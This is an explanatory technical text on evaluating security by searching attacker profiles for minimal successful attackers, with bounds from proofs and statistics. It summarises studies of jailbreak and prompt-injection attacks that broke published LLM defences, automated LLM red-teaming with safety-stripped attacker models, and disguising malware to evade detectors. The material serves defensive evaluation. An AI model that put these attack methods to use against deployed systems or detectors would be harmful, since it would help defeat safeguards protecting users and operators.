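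### The procedure

A capability here means one increment of knowledge, resources or access, such as a higher query limit or a copy of the training data.

1. Fix the attacker's goal, the success threshold, the ceiling (the strongest profile worth considering) and the search effort for each profile, for example 40 hours of expert work.
2. Start with the weakest profile.
3. Try every attack open to someone with that profile, including adaptive attacks designed against this system's defences.
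4. If no attack reaches the threshold, record what you tried and how long it took, then add one capability. If you could add any of several, put each resulting profile on a list to test.
5. If an attack reaches the threshold, remove capabilities one by one until you reach a profile that succeeds while every profile just below it fails.
6. Cross off every profile that is stronger than a successful one.
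7. Continue until you have settled every profile on the list or reached the ceiling on every branch.

In *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) strengthen attackers in a similar way. They studied a system whose language-model agents can run commands on a computer. They rate each attacker on four scales from 0 to 1, for network reach, control over the messages the agents read, influence over plug-ins, and access to the computer itself. Testers can raise these ratings step by step to see which added capability gets the attacker past a particular barrier.

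Most of the work is in step 3. Carlini and colleagues warn that running even the best published attacks with their default settings isn't enough, because their inventors tuned them against older defences. Testers have to ask why a defence might stop an existing attack, then change the attack or design a new one.

### Eight tests or six

In the invented cheque service, attackers had one of three levels of access: labels only, scores and similar data, or both of those plus the weights. They also had one of four query limits, ranging from 100 to 100,000 per cheque. Of the twelve resulting profiles, three were minimal at a 50% threshold.

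Testers who go row by row from the weakest profile first try labels with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 queries, and succeed with 100,000. They then try scores and similar data with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, and finally weights with 100, for a total of eight tests. They can skip the other four profiles because each is stronger than one that has succeeded.

A staircase search is quicker. It starts with an attacker who gets the least information (labels) and the most queries (100,000). After each success the testers lower the query limit, and after each failure they give the attacker more information.

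| Test | Profile | Success rate | Other profiles settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Labels, 100,000 queries | 62% | Scores or weights with 100,000 succeed |
| 2 | Labels, 10,000 | 31% | Labels with 1,000 or 100 fail |
| 3 | Scores and similar data, 10,000 | 57% | Weights with 10,000 succeed |
| 4 | Scores and similar data, 1,000 | 28% | Scores and similar data with 100 fail |
| 5 | Weights, 1,000 | 88% | None |
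| 6 | Weights, 100 | 71% | None |

Each test removes a whole row or column from consideration, so a grid with m rows and n columns takes at most m + n − 1 tests. With ten levels of information and twenty query limits, that is at most 29 tests instead of as many as 200. Any search of the cheque service's grid needs at least five tests. Testers have to see each of the three minimal attackers succeed. They also have to see two attackers fail, one with labels and 10,000 queries and one with scores and 1,000 queries. No attacker stronger than either of these fails, so their failures can't be inferred from another test.

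The staircase also replaces failures with successes, which usually take less time. Testers can stop as soon as an attack reaches the threshold, but they have to use up the whole search effort before recording a failure. If a failure takes 40 hours and a success takes 10, the row-by-row search takes 230 hours and the staircase takes 120.

Either search finds a minimum only among the profiles on the grid. The crossing point for labels lies between 10,000 and 100,000 queries. To narrow it down, the testers could try about 32,000 next, then keep halving the remaining range on a logarithmic scale. Three tests in all would place the crossing point within a factor of about 1.3.

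Testers can fill in a row faster by running an attack with 100,000 queries and noting when each cheque first gets through. They can then calculate the success rate for every lower limit. These rates may be too low, though, because an attack planned for 100,000 queries might spend the first 1,000 exploring, while an attacker who had only 1,000 would use them differently.

### Why the first success is not enough

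Suppose the testers skip steps 5 to 7 and stop at the first attack that works. If they raise the query limit first, they test attackers with labels and 100, 1,000, 10,000 and then 100,000 queries, and report the last. If they raise knowledge first, they keep the limit at 100 queries while going from labels to scores to weights, and report an attacker with the weights and 100 queries. If they alternate, starting with queries, they report an attacker with scores and similar data and 10,000 queries.

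All three reports are true, but each would mislead a bank that relied on it alone. A bank that read only the report about labels might cap queries at 50,000 per cheque and assume it was safe, but an attacker with scores and similar data needs only 10,000.

The first attacker to succeed may not be a minimal one. If the testers try labels with 100 queries, then scores with 100, scores with 1,000, and finally weights with 1,000, only the last attacker might succeed. Weights with 100 queries could also be enough, but the testers haven't tried that combination. They would discover this only by removing capabilities from the successful attacker.

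### The same search on circuits

*Systematic Classification of Attackers via Bounded Model Checking* (Rothstein-Morris, Sun and Chattopadhyay, 2019) turned this search into an algorithm for computer hardware. In its model, an attacker controls some of a circuit's components and can set their values at any time. One attacker is stronger than another if it controls the same components and at least one more. The attacker's goal is to violate a requirement, for example that a certain signal never switches on.

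The algorithm first tests an attacker who controls every component that could affect the requirement. If that attacker fails, the search ends. Otherwise, it starts again with an attacker who controls nothing and tests sets of components in order of size, smallest first. It skips any set that contains a smaller set with which an attacker has already succeeded.

One of their examples has three components: two gates and a memory cell. An attacker who controls all three succeeds, and one who controls none fails. Of the three attackers who control a single component, two succeed. The algorithm doesn't need to test any pairs, because every pair includes a component that is enough on its own. It therefore makes five checks instead of the eight needed to test every set.

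For each check, a program called a SAT solver works out whether any attack exists within a given number of time steps. In a larger circuit, 66 memory cells could affect one of the requirements. With attacks limited to one step, every minimal attacker the algorithm found controlled two cells. With ten steps, it found 27 attackers who each needed only one cell, so the one-step limit had made the minimum look too high. Raising the limit to 20 or 30 steps did not change the result.

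Allowing longer attacks also reduced the number of checks, from 47,378 with one step to 9,948 with ten. Once the algorithm had found the 27 single cells, it could skip every larger set that contained one of them. A more thorough search for weak attackers can therefore reduce the number of stronger attackers to check.

*A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) describes k-zero-day safety, an older measure for computer networks that counts how many previously unknown flaws an attacker needs to reach a target. The count doesn't show which flaws the attacker needs or how hard they are to find. Rothstein-Morris and colleagues list the sets themselves, so a designer can see which components to protect.

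### Starting from the strongest attacker

Testers can also start at the ceiling and remove capabilities. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, assumes an attacker with a lot of computing power because it tests whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. Starting at the ceiling also makes sense for a rating. It usually produces a working attack, and if it doesn't, the testers can check their methods before working for weeks on weaker profiles.

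The result still depends on order when testers work downwards from a strong attacker. On the cheque grid, testers who take away queries first end with the weights and 100 queries after five tests, while those who take away knowledge first end with labels and 100,000 queries after four. Testers also can't always weaken an attack without changing its method, since removing the weights forces them to replace any gradient-based attack.

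The direction of the search also affects how much the testers can infer from each result. If an attack succeeds, they know that every stronger attacker can succeed too, by running the same attack. This holds even if the testers are poor at finding attacks. If they find no successful attack, they can infer that weaker attackers would also fail, but only if they haven't missed an attack.

In the staircase search, the testers never try an attacker with only labels and 1,000 queries. They infer that this attacker fails because one with labels and 10,000 queries reached only 31%. Suppose they have missed an attack that gets 55% of cheques through using only labels and 1,000 queries. They have then wrongly counted three attackers as failing: labels with 1,000 queries, labels with 10,000, and scores with 1,000. The attacker with labels and 1,000 queries replaces two of the three minimal attackers,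 leaving only the one with the weights and 100 queries from the original list. A row-by-row search would have given the testers another chance to find the attack, because it includes a test of labels with 1,000 queries.

This has happened with image classifiers. Some defences distort the gradients so that gradient-based attacks fail, which Carlini and colleagues call gradient masking. An attacker who sees only labels may still succeed by querying the model. Testers who tried only the gradient-based attack would conclude that the strong attacker fails, then wrongly infer that weaker ones fail too. A reasonable compromise is to use the staircase to find the minimal attackers quickly, then spend any remaining effort on weak profiles not yet tested directly.

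### How long to search at each step

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker worked on seven defences over many rounds. Five of them eventually broke:

| Defence | Round in which it broke |
|---|---|
| Cleaning up the input | 39 |
| Security instructions to the model | 49 |
| Markers that separate instructions from data | 84 |
| Ranking some instructions above others | 247 |
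| Placing untrusted text between trusted instructions | 277 |

Output filtering and a combination of several layers both held. The testers would have broken two defences if they had stopped after 50 rounds, three after 100, and all five after 300.

In all five breaks, leak scores stayed near zero, then jumped to 0.9 or more in a single round. Testers who gave up for lack of visible progress would have missed every one. This is a good reason to fix the search effort in advance and give every attacker profile the same amount. Otherwise a profile may look weak only because the testers stopped searching sooner.

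Search effort also needs a unit that covers all the work. *SIR* counts how many attempts its own attack and an earlier one, MUZZLE, make before first succeeding against an agent that operates a computer. Each is allowed ten attempts per task. SIR needs about half as many as MUZZLE, but the count understates the difference because MUZZLE also tests ideas on a separate language model before each attempt. The averages include only the tasks that each attack eventually breaks, which for MUZZLE are fewer and easier.

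For some attacks, searching is part of the attack. *GPT-Red* (2026) found that success rose with the number of queries to the model under attack, both when the attacker tried many independent prompts and when it revised its prompt. Queries that an attacker has to repeat for each new target belong in the attacker profile, while those the testers used once to develop a reusable attack count towards discovery.

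### Checking the results

Carlini and colleagues proposed several checks for mistakes in 2019, when most of this research concerned altered images. The main check is that a more capable attacker must not succeed less often. If an attack succeeds less often when it may change an image more, or if an attacker with the model's weights does worse than one without them, the stronger attack is flawed. They recommend examining the images on which only the weaker attacker succeeded, since these may show what the stronger attack is missing.

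An attacker with no limits should always succeed, because they can replace the image with one that really belongs to the desired class. For the cheque service, the testers could submit genuine cheques in place of the altered ones. The service should accept all but the few that it wrongly rejects. If it accepts only 60%, the test software may be faulty, and the same fault might explain low success rates elsewhere in the grid.

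Some checks test whether the attack itself is strong enough. If doubling the number of iterations raises the success rate, the testers stopped too early. If random guessing finds an altered image that a sophisticated attack missed, the sophisticated attack needs improvement. Testers can also switch off the defence and attack what remains. If the attack still fails, it is probably broken, so its failure against the full system is little evidence of resilience.

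None of these checks can prove that a search was good enough. A set of equally poor attacks could pass the first check, with success rates that rise smoothly from 2% to 10%, even though the best attacks would reach 80%.

### The best of 576 attacks

One way to reduce that risk is to try far more attacks. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022), Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues broke well-known attacks on classifiers into interchangeable parts, such as the formula to maximise and the method for taking each step. They recombined the parts into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. All 576 assume the attacker has the model's weights.

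From these they built the Pareto Ensemble Attack, which isn't a single attack but a record of the best result at each budget. The budget of an attack is

budget = size of the change to the input + θ × computing time

where θ is how much the attacker cares about time. For each budget, the Pareto Ensemble Attack takes whichever of the 576 attacks leaves the model with the lowest accuracy. No single attack was best at every budget.

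On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Sheatsley and colleagues compared the smallest changes that reduced accuracy below 1%, ignoring computing time:

| How they measured the change | Best well-known attack | Best of all the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels changed | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Overall distance from the original | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Largest change to any pixel | 0.24 | 0.22 |

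The budgets are on a normalised scale. Testers who used only the well-known attacks would have overstated the minimum by a factor of two when measuring overall distance, but by less than a tenth when measuring the largest change to a pixel. Two well-known attacks, DeepFool and FAB, reduced accuracy sharply with almost no change to the images, but they counted as failures because they never got accuracy below 1%. With a slightly easier threshold, they might have been among the attacks that needed the smallest budgets.

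The Pareto Ensemble Attack estimates S(c), the success rate of the best possible attack, better than any single attack could. However, it includes only the best of the attacks somebody tried, as Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge.

It also picks one attack for the whole set of images, whereas Carlini and colleagues recommend picking the best attack for each image. Suppose one attack gets cheques 1 to 60 of 200 accepted, and another gets cheques 51 to 110 accepted. Each succeeds on 30% of the cheques, but together they succeed on 55%, which is above a 50% threshold. The combined figure is fair only if the attacker has enough queries to try both. If each attack uses 10,000 queries per cheque, testers should credit the 55% to an attacker with 20,000 queries per cheque.

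### Four attackers and 37 malware detectors

In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) strengthened an attacker by giving it more knowledge while keeping its goal and the permitted changes the same. Their detector has three layers. The first checks a program against signatures, or byte patterns from known malware. The second is a model that examines the file without running it, and the third is a slower model that examines the program's behavior in an emulator. They tested 37 versions, which differ in their training data and in how readily the second layer classifies a program without passing it to the third.

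The weakest attacker knows nothing about the detector and practises on a public model. Another knows the signatures, another has the second-layer model, and the strongest has both. Neither of the middle two has everything the other has, so there are two routes from the weakest attacker to the strongest. Ponte and colleagues started with 700 malicious programs and disguised them by adding harmless content that left their behaviour unchanged. They counted the attacker as successful on a program if any available disguise worked.

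Attacks carried over to the complete detector more often as the attacker's knowledge grew. In the version that always consults the third layer before clearing a program, the first layer's signatures stopped about 75% of attacks when the attacker didn't know them, whether or not the attacker had the second-layer model. They stopped about 25% when the attacker knew them. Testers who stopped after giving the attacker the model would have missed how much the first layer relied on secrecy. Vendors often store signatures on customers' computers, so they may be hard to keep secret.

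That version was also the most robust against almost every attacker. In some of the faster versions, the second layer clears many programs by itself, so an attacker who fools that layer beats the whole detector.

These results probably understate what the attackers could do. Ponte and colleagues designed attacks against the first two layers and then tested them on the complete detector, without letting the attacker learn from its outputs. They say querying the full system would have been too slow. At four seconds per query, 500 queries for each of 700 programs would take about 16 days for one attack on one version. They built a separate set of attacks for each attacker, although the strongest attacker could also have used the other three sets.

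### Giving capabilities back

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) strengthens an attacker in much smaller steps. The attacker disguises Android malware by inserting pieces of code from harmless apps. Each piece is one capability, and there are 3,143 of them for the kind of detector in this experiment. REPLICANT uses reinforcement learning to choose which pieces to insert. The paper compares it with an older attack, APG, which always picks the piece that seems most useful at that moment.

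They first withheld half the pieces and trained seven detectors to resist attacks made with the other half. They then tested the detectors against an attacker who had only the half used in training, and restored a tenth of the full set at a time until the attacker had every piece. In these tests the attacker could see each detector's scores and query it without limit.

| Attack used to train the detectors | REPLICANT's success with half the pieces | With all the pieces |
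|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 8.7% | 91.3% |
| APG | 49.5% | 96.1% |

An attacker with half the pieces falls short of a 50% threshold on average against both groups of detectors, though by only half a percentage point against those trained on APG. With all the pieces, the attacker easily passes the threshold against both. Testing with only the original half would have made the detectors trained on REPLICANT look very strong, and testing with only the full set would have made the two groups look almost equally bad.

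The pieces aren't interchangeable, so "60% of the pieces" doesn't fully describe an attacker. The testers might restore the most useful ones in the first step or the last, and a different order could change when the attack first succeeds. To find a minimal attacker, the testers would also have to remove pieces from a successful set, as in step 5, because an attacker might need only a dozen of the right ones.

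### Starting again after a repair

Once the testers have found the minimal attackers, the developer will usually try to stop them. The testers then have to restart the search from the weakest profile, because the repair may have made the system easier for weaker attackers to beat. Suppose the cheque vendor retrains its classifier on cheques from the attack that used scores and 10,000 queries, and that attack's success rate falls from 57% to 34%. But the retraining also makes the classifier worse at spotting other alterations, and a new attack that uses only labels gets 52% of cheques through with 10,000 queries. The repair has stopped the first attack but lowered the resilience level, which testers would miss if they retested the old attacker and continued upwards from there.

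Repeating the old attacks is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and shows what the repair did. Jamshidi and colleagues test their agent system before and after each repair with the same attackers, settings and random seed. They accept a repair only if it lowers overall exposure and makes every internal barrier less likely to fail. Their defences cut the probability of a successful attack by 0.10 but also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 93% to 89%. This design makes it easy to attribute the improvement to the defences. But the attacks were fixed in advance, so the results don't show what an attacker would do after learning about the repair.

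The best attack can change completely from one model to another. When Sheatsley and colleagues trained their MNIST model to resist attacks, the ten attacks that had worked best on the original model had a median rank of 445th out of 576 on the new one, with changes to the input measured by overall distance. Someone who tested the new model with only those ten attacks would have concluded that it was much safer than it was.

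McFadden and colleagues repeated the cycle 15 times. In each round they trained a new attacker against the current detector, added its successful disguises to the training data and retrained the detector. They did this once with REPLICANT and once with APG, this time with all the pieces available throughout, and then tested both groups of detectors against both attacks:

| Attack used for hardening | REPLICANT's success afterwards | APG's success afterwards |
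|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Some cases are far more extreme than the averages. After hardening against APG, a random forest (a detector that combines many decision trees) let through 7.8% of APG's disguised programs but 77.4% of REPLICANT's. A developer who tested it only with APG, the attack used in training, would have thought the problem was solved.

The attacker has to search more as the detector improves. With a fixed amount of training per round, REPLICANT almost stopped finding new disguises after five rounds. When McFadden and colleagues doubled its training every five rounds, it kept finding them until the end. It had therefore stalled because it searched too little, although it would have looked as if the detector had become resilient.

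Automated attackers can also become repetitive. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found that attacks on a language model became less varied when the attacker and the defender trained together. Changes in attack length explain part of the decline, and the experiment didn't cover human attackers or attacks over several turns. Still, an attacker that keeps failing after many rounds may have run out of variety, so a new attacker built differently is a better test than another round with the old one.

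Routine updates can undo a repair too. Malware changes over time, so developers retrain their detectors on recent examples. When McFadden and colleagues retrained their hardened detectors this way every month, the success rate of an attacker trained beforehand rose from 0.1% to 19.4%, averaged over three years. When they added a round of attacks and retraining to each update, the rate stayed at 0.6%. But that attacker never adapted to the updated detectors, so testers would need to restart the search after each update to find out how well a new attacker could do.

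## What follows when no attack is found

Testers can reach the strongest attacker profile on their list without finding an attack that works. Even when they find one, they usually also report weaker profiles at which every attempt failed. These failures support much weaker conclusions than a single success does, even though they look reassuring.

### What a success proves and a failure doesn't

S(c) is the success rate of the best attack open to profile c, so if any attack open to c reaches the success threshold, S(c) does too. Then either c or some weaker profile is a minimal successful attacker, which makes c an upper bound on the minimum.

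Suppose the testers try 50 attacks open to profile b and all of them fall short. S(b) also depends on attacks that nobody has thought of, so the testers can conclude that b fails only if they also know that the best attack was among the 50 or that no attack can do better than some figure below the threshold. An exhaustive search would establish the first, and a mathematical proof would establish the second. Without either, the failures set no lower bound on the minimum, which could be as low as the weakest profile on the list.

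Exhaustive searches for attacks are rare. Rothstein-Morris and colleagues searched circuits for every attack up to a chosen number of time steps, but with a limit of one step, the search overestimated how strong an attacker had to be to succeed. A chatbot can't be searched exhaustively because nobody can list all the possible prompts.

An upper bound should also rest on an attack that somebody has checked, because a reported success may not be real. *Agentic Security* (2026), on automated penetration testing, describes a test program that reported many jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. Scorers that look for telltale words catch about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless responses. If 10 of 1,000 attempts really work, such a scorer flags 9 of them along with 297 harmless responses, so only about 3% of the reported jailbreaks are real.

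### A proof and an attack around the same minimum

For image classifiers, a certified bound can supply the missing premise by proving mathematically that no attack within a stated limit can succeed. Randomised smoothing, a widely used method, runs the classifier on many copies of an image, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common label. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out how far an attacker can change the original image before that label could change.

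Suppose the vendor of the invented cheque service smooths its classifier this way. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. The noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.5. For one altered cheque, the testers establish that at least 90% of all possible noisy copies get the label "altered". With p for this share, the label is safe against every change smaller than

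R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. For 90% it is 1.28, so R is 0.64. A change of that size could alter 100 pixels by about 16 of the usual 255 brightness levels each.

The proof uses the worst classifier that fits the evidence. A change to the image shifts all of its noisy copies. The worst classifier makes its 10% of mistakes on the copies that lie farthest in the direction of the shift, because the shift increases their share the most. After a change of 0.4, even that classifier would label 68% of the copies "altered". At 0.64 the share labeled "altered" falls to 50%, and beyond that the other label could be in the majority.

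The testers also attack the smoothed classifier and get this cheque accepted with a change of 1.1. The smallest change that works therefore lies between 0.64 and 1.1. A better attack would reduce the upper figure. If more noisy copies let the testers raise p to 95%, the lower figure would rise to 0.82. Cohen and colleagues prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone, so closing the rest of the gap would require more information about the classifier.

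The proof has a small chance of error because the testers estimate p from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certified radius was too large. With those settings, the formula can't certify more than about 3.8σ, even for a classifier that no change could fool. They point out that an attacker can stay inside the radius and push the vote close enough to a tie that the system declines to answer. The cheque service would have to treat a declined answer as a rejection, or the attacker would succeed even though the proof holds.

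### From one image to a success rate

A resilience level concerns an attacker's success rate, so testers need to bound that rate over a whole collection of images. Verification software can do this by calculating the range of outputs each layer of a network could produce for any permitted input, and splitting the problem into smaller ones when the range is too wide to give an answer. For each image, the software proves that no permitted change alters the label, finds one that does, or runs out of time.

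Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give results for networks trained to make such proofs easier. The software had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The first two networks differ only in width. For both, the attacker could change every pixel value by up to 2 of 255 levels, and for the third row the limit was 8.

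| Network and limit | Proved safe | Undecided | Broken, or wrong from the start | Possible error rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary width, 2 levels | 66.0% | 6.6% | 27.4% | 27.4% to 34.0% |
| Wide, 2 levels | 60.3% | 14.3% | 25.4% | 25.4% to 39.7% |
| Ordinary width, 8 levels | 35.5% | 1.3% | 63.2% | 63.2% to 64.5% |

The last column gives the two bounds. If all the undecided images are safe, the first network's error rate is 27.4%; if an attacker can cause errors on all of them, it is 34.0%. At a success threshold of 25%, the attack is feasible against both networks in the first two rows, and at 40% the proofs rule it out for both. At 30%, it is unknown whether the attack is feasible against either network.

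The software proved a larger share of the images safe for the network of ordinary width than for the wide one. This doesn't show which network is harder to break, because the wide network's range contains the other's entire range. The network in the third row has a much narrower range, but it gets 42.8% of the images wrong before anyone attacks it.

### Which attackers a proof covers

Within its limit, a proof covers more attackers than any test could. The label won't change even if the attacker knows the weights and has unlimited queries and computing power. The limit is on access, because it concerns what the attacker can do to the input. A cheque forger who can print a new image isn't restricted to a change of 0.64, so the proof doesn't cover that attacker.

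Proofs can also cover attackers with access to training data. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies the same idea to an attacker who changes the labels of some training examples. The bound is on the number of flipped labels rather than the size of a change to an image.

For language models, the limit is harder to state. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) notes that the usual noise has no direct equivalent in text, because a number can't be added to a word. It proposes deleting random parts of the user's message while leaving the developer's instructions intact. The proof therefore covers only attackers who can change the user's message but not the instructions.

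Another defence, SmoothLLM, randomly changes characters in the prompt and combines the model's responses to each version. Its original certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested this on two kinds of attack and found that their success rates declined gradually instead of dropping to zero. It therefore replaces "always fails" with "fails with probability at least 1 − ε" and estimates the decline from data. The new assumption is more realistic, but it is based on the attacks tested. If an attacker finds a kind of jailbreak that withstands more character changes, the assumption no longer holds and the certificate guarantees nothing, even though the mathematics is still correct.

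Size is another obstacle. The largest network Ladner and colleagues list has 138 million parameters, while large language models have billions. In the competition's sentence-classification task, each network has about 4,000 parameters and takes a 30-number summary of a sentence as input. The proof covers only that small network, not the language model that produced the summary.

Some recent work makes certificates faster to compute by approximating the classifier. Smoothing normally takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the model per input. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) uses a single run to estimate the effect of the noise, then samples from a much simpler distribution. This is up to 494 times faster on small devices. The paper describes the guarantee as formal, but the calculation assumes that part of the network is linear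 near the input and that the resulting scores follow a bell curve. The lower bound on p therefore applies to the approximation, and testers would also need to bound the approximation's error before applying it to the real classifier.

Verification software can also be wrong. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks to misclassify particular inputs while behaving correctly on the inputs around them. They kept only the 206 planted errors that a strong attack could not find. When they ran leading verification programs on these networks, they found bugs in three of the programs, including α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition. In that competition, α,β-CROWN gave one answer that was wrong or lacked the required evidence, and the fourth-place program gave 94 such answers. A claim that no attack can succeed should therefore name the program and version used,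 and a second program should check the result where possible.

When a system does much better under the best attack than its proof guarantees, the proof could be too conservative or the attack too weak. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), the detector did better under attack than its certificates guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper concludes that the certificates are conservative. But the attacks were developed against a different model, so a stronger attack might narrow the gap. The two percentages also have different denominators, since the result under attack counts only inputs the detector originally classified correctly, while the certified figure counts all inputs.

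### No success in a thousand tries

Where no proof is available, testers often turn to statistics. Suppose they draw 1,000 attacks at random from some collection and none of them works. If a share p of the collection works, the probability that n independent draws all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 1,000 draws, p is 0.299%, or roughly 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives bounds of 0.57% for 520 prompts and 0.14% for 2,100, two common test sizes.

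The calculation is correct, but it only puts an upper limit on how common working attacks are in that collection, whereas S(c) depends on the best attack, however rare. None of FAR.AI's 1,000 random variants worked on two of the models, but a 0.3% success rate would still mean over 300,000 jailbreaks among the more than 100 million possible combinations.

Finding no attack also gives less assurance than it seems to against an attacker with the same budget as the testers. If the true share of successful draws is 0.3%, an attacker who makes 1,000 fresh draws has a 95% chance of at least one success. The testers had a 5% chance of seeing none, which is the chance of error the confidence level allows.

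The draws must also be independent. A thousand prompts written from 40 templates, 25 from each, contain less information than a thousand unrelated ones. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 prompts count as about 294 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 1%. Kaur calls this a rough approximation and recommends a model that represents the correlation directly.

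Averages can hide differences between requests too. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each harmful request its own chance of success. Suppose one request in 100 works half the time and the others never work, so the average is 0.5%. An attacker who picks one request at random and repeats it 1,000 times has about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, while an attacker who picks a new request at random each time has about a 99% chance. A reader who sees only the average can't tell which figure applies.

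### An attacker who learns

Real attackers can use each response to choose their next attempt. Their attempts are then neither independent nor drawn from the testers' collection, so the bound doesn't cover them. For example, a bicycle lock with four wheels has 10,000 combinations. Someone who tries 1,000 at random will fail about 90% of the time, and can then correctly conclude that fewer than 0.3% of combinations open the lock. But if each wheel clicks at the right digit, a thief who listens needs at most 40 tries, a weakness that testing more random combinations wouldn't reveal.

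Learning from earlier attempts doesn't always help an attacker. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), an attacking model had ten turns to jailbreak a target and could see how its earlier attempts had gone. In the first experiments, it did no better than ten independent repetitions of its first turn, so the formula for independent attempts would have been about right for that attacker. But testers have to run the comparison to find this out, and the result applies only to the attacker they tested.

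### Failed searches that misled

The best-known examples are defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. *The Attacker Moves Second* used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Those original tests may not have been unusually lazy. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, had found the same problem in image classifiers by testing the searches instead of the defences. For each image, they kept all but the last layer of the defended network and trained a new last layer to separate slightly changed versions of the image from versions at the edge of the permitted change. Any version at the edge would fool this new classifier, so it had a known weakness. They then ran the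 defence's original evaluation against it. If the evaluation missed the known weakness, its failure to find one in the real defence was little evidence that the defence was robust.

The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. Later attacks had already broken nine of the 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. They also ran a purely random attack on each modified network to measure how hard the test was, because finding a weakness that random guessing would also find does not show that a search is effective.

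Finding a planted weakness doesn't prove that a search is good enough, because the real weakness may be harder to find. Zhou and colleagues' networks contained errors that were designed to be harder to find, and strong attacks missed all 206 of them.

### When the testers are weaker than the target

A search can also fail because the attacker isn't capable enough. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, using language models as both attackers and targets. They removed the safety training from 22 openly released models by fine-tuning them on about 1,500 harmful examples, so that none would refuse to attack. These models attacked 29 targets, including closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, in more than 600 pairings.

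Each attacker used up to four published methods that imitate human jailbreakers, on 50 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful if any of up to 25 attempts at a request worked, and each pair's result was the success rate of its best method. Panfilov and colleagues measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects.

Attackers with higher exam scores succeeded more often, and the increase was close to linear. For a given target, success depended on the gap between the two models:

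gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

Plotted against this gap, the success rate forms a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The median curve across the targets is

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(1.73 × gap − 0.79))

The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62% on the exam. Panfilov and colleagues assume 89.8% for a human tester. The formula then gives these success rates:

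| Target's exam score | Attacker scoring 62% | Attacker scoring 89.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 31% | 89% |
| 80% | 9% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 2% | 31% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 11% |

At a success threshold of 50%, testers who use the weaker attacker against the target that scores 80% will record that the attack failed, although the stronger attacker would succeed 64% of the time. The difference comes from the attacker, whose ability is part of the expertise in its profile, so the first result applies only to attackers of that ability. That result also goes out of date when somebody releases a better open model, because an attacker with the same budget can then reach the success rate in the right-hand column. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems whenever that happens.

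The bottom rows are a problem for testers. If models keep improving and the curve holds, human testers will find fewer jailbreaks, whether or not the safeguards improve. Their falling success rate would then be weak evidence of resilience against the next generation of attacking models.

The curve fits most of the targets well. The version fitted to the Qwen2.5 family also predicted the results for the closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI, which were more capable than every attacker. But four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores suggest. Panfilov and colleagues suspect the cause was two kinds of safety training, one of which also made models refuse harmless requests. Later Llama releases returned to the trend. A developer can therefore move a model off the curve, so testers can't rely on it to predict a rating without attacking the model.

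The forecast for human testers is less certain. An exam score is an odd measure of a professional jailbreaker's skill, and people reuse tricks from one request to the next, which these methods don't. The UK AI Security Institute's specialists were still breaking leading models within hours in 2026, although they had more access than an outsider would. Exam scores could also underrate a model that has learned to attack, such as the one in *GPT-Red*. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but note that such models have often done poorly against newer targets. A stronger method also shifts the curve, so the percentages in the table apply only to the four methods in the study.

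### When a failed search is evidence

If a good team works for weeks and finds no attack, that is some evidence that the system is resilient, provided that the team would probably have found an attack if one existed.

Kaur's framework makes this precise. Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign of testing succeeds if the system is unsafe, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds if the system is acceptable. After n independent campaigns without a success,

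new odds that the system is unsafe = old odds × [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

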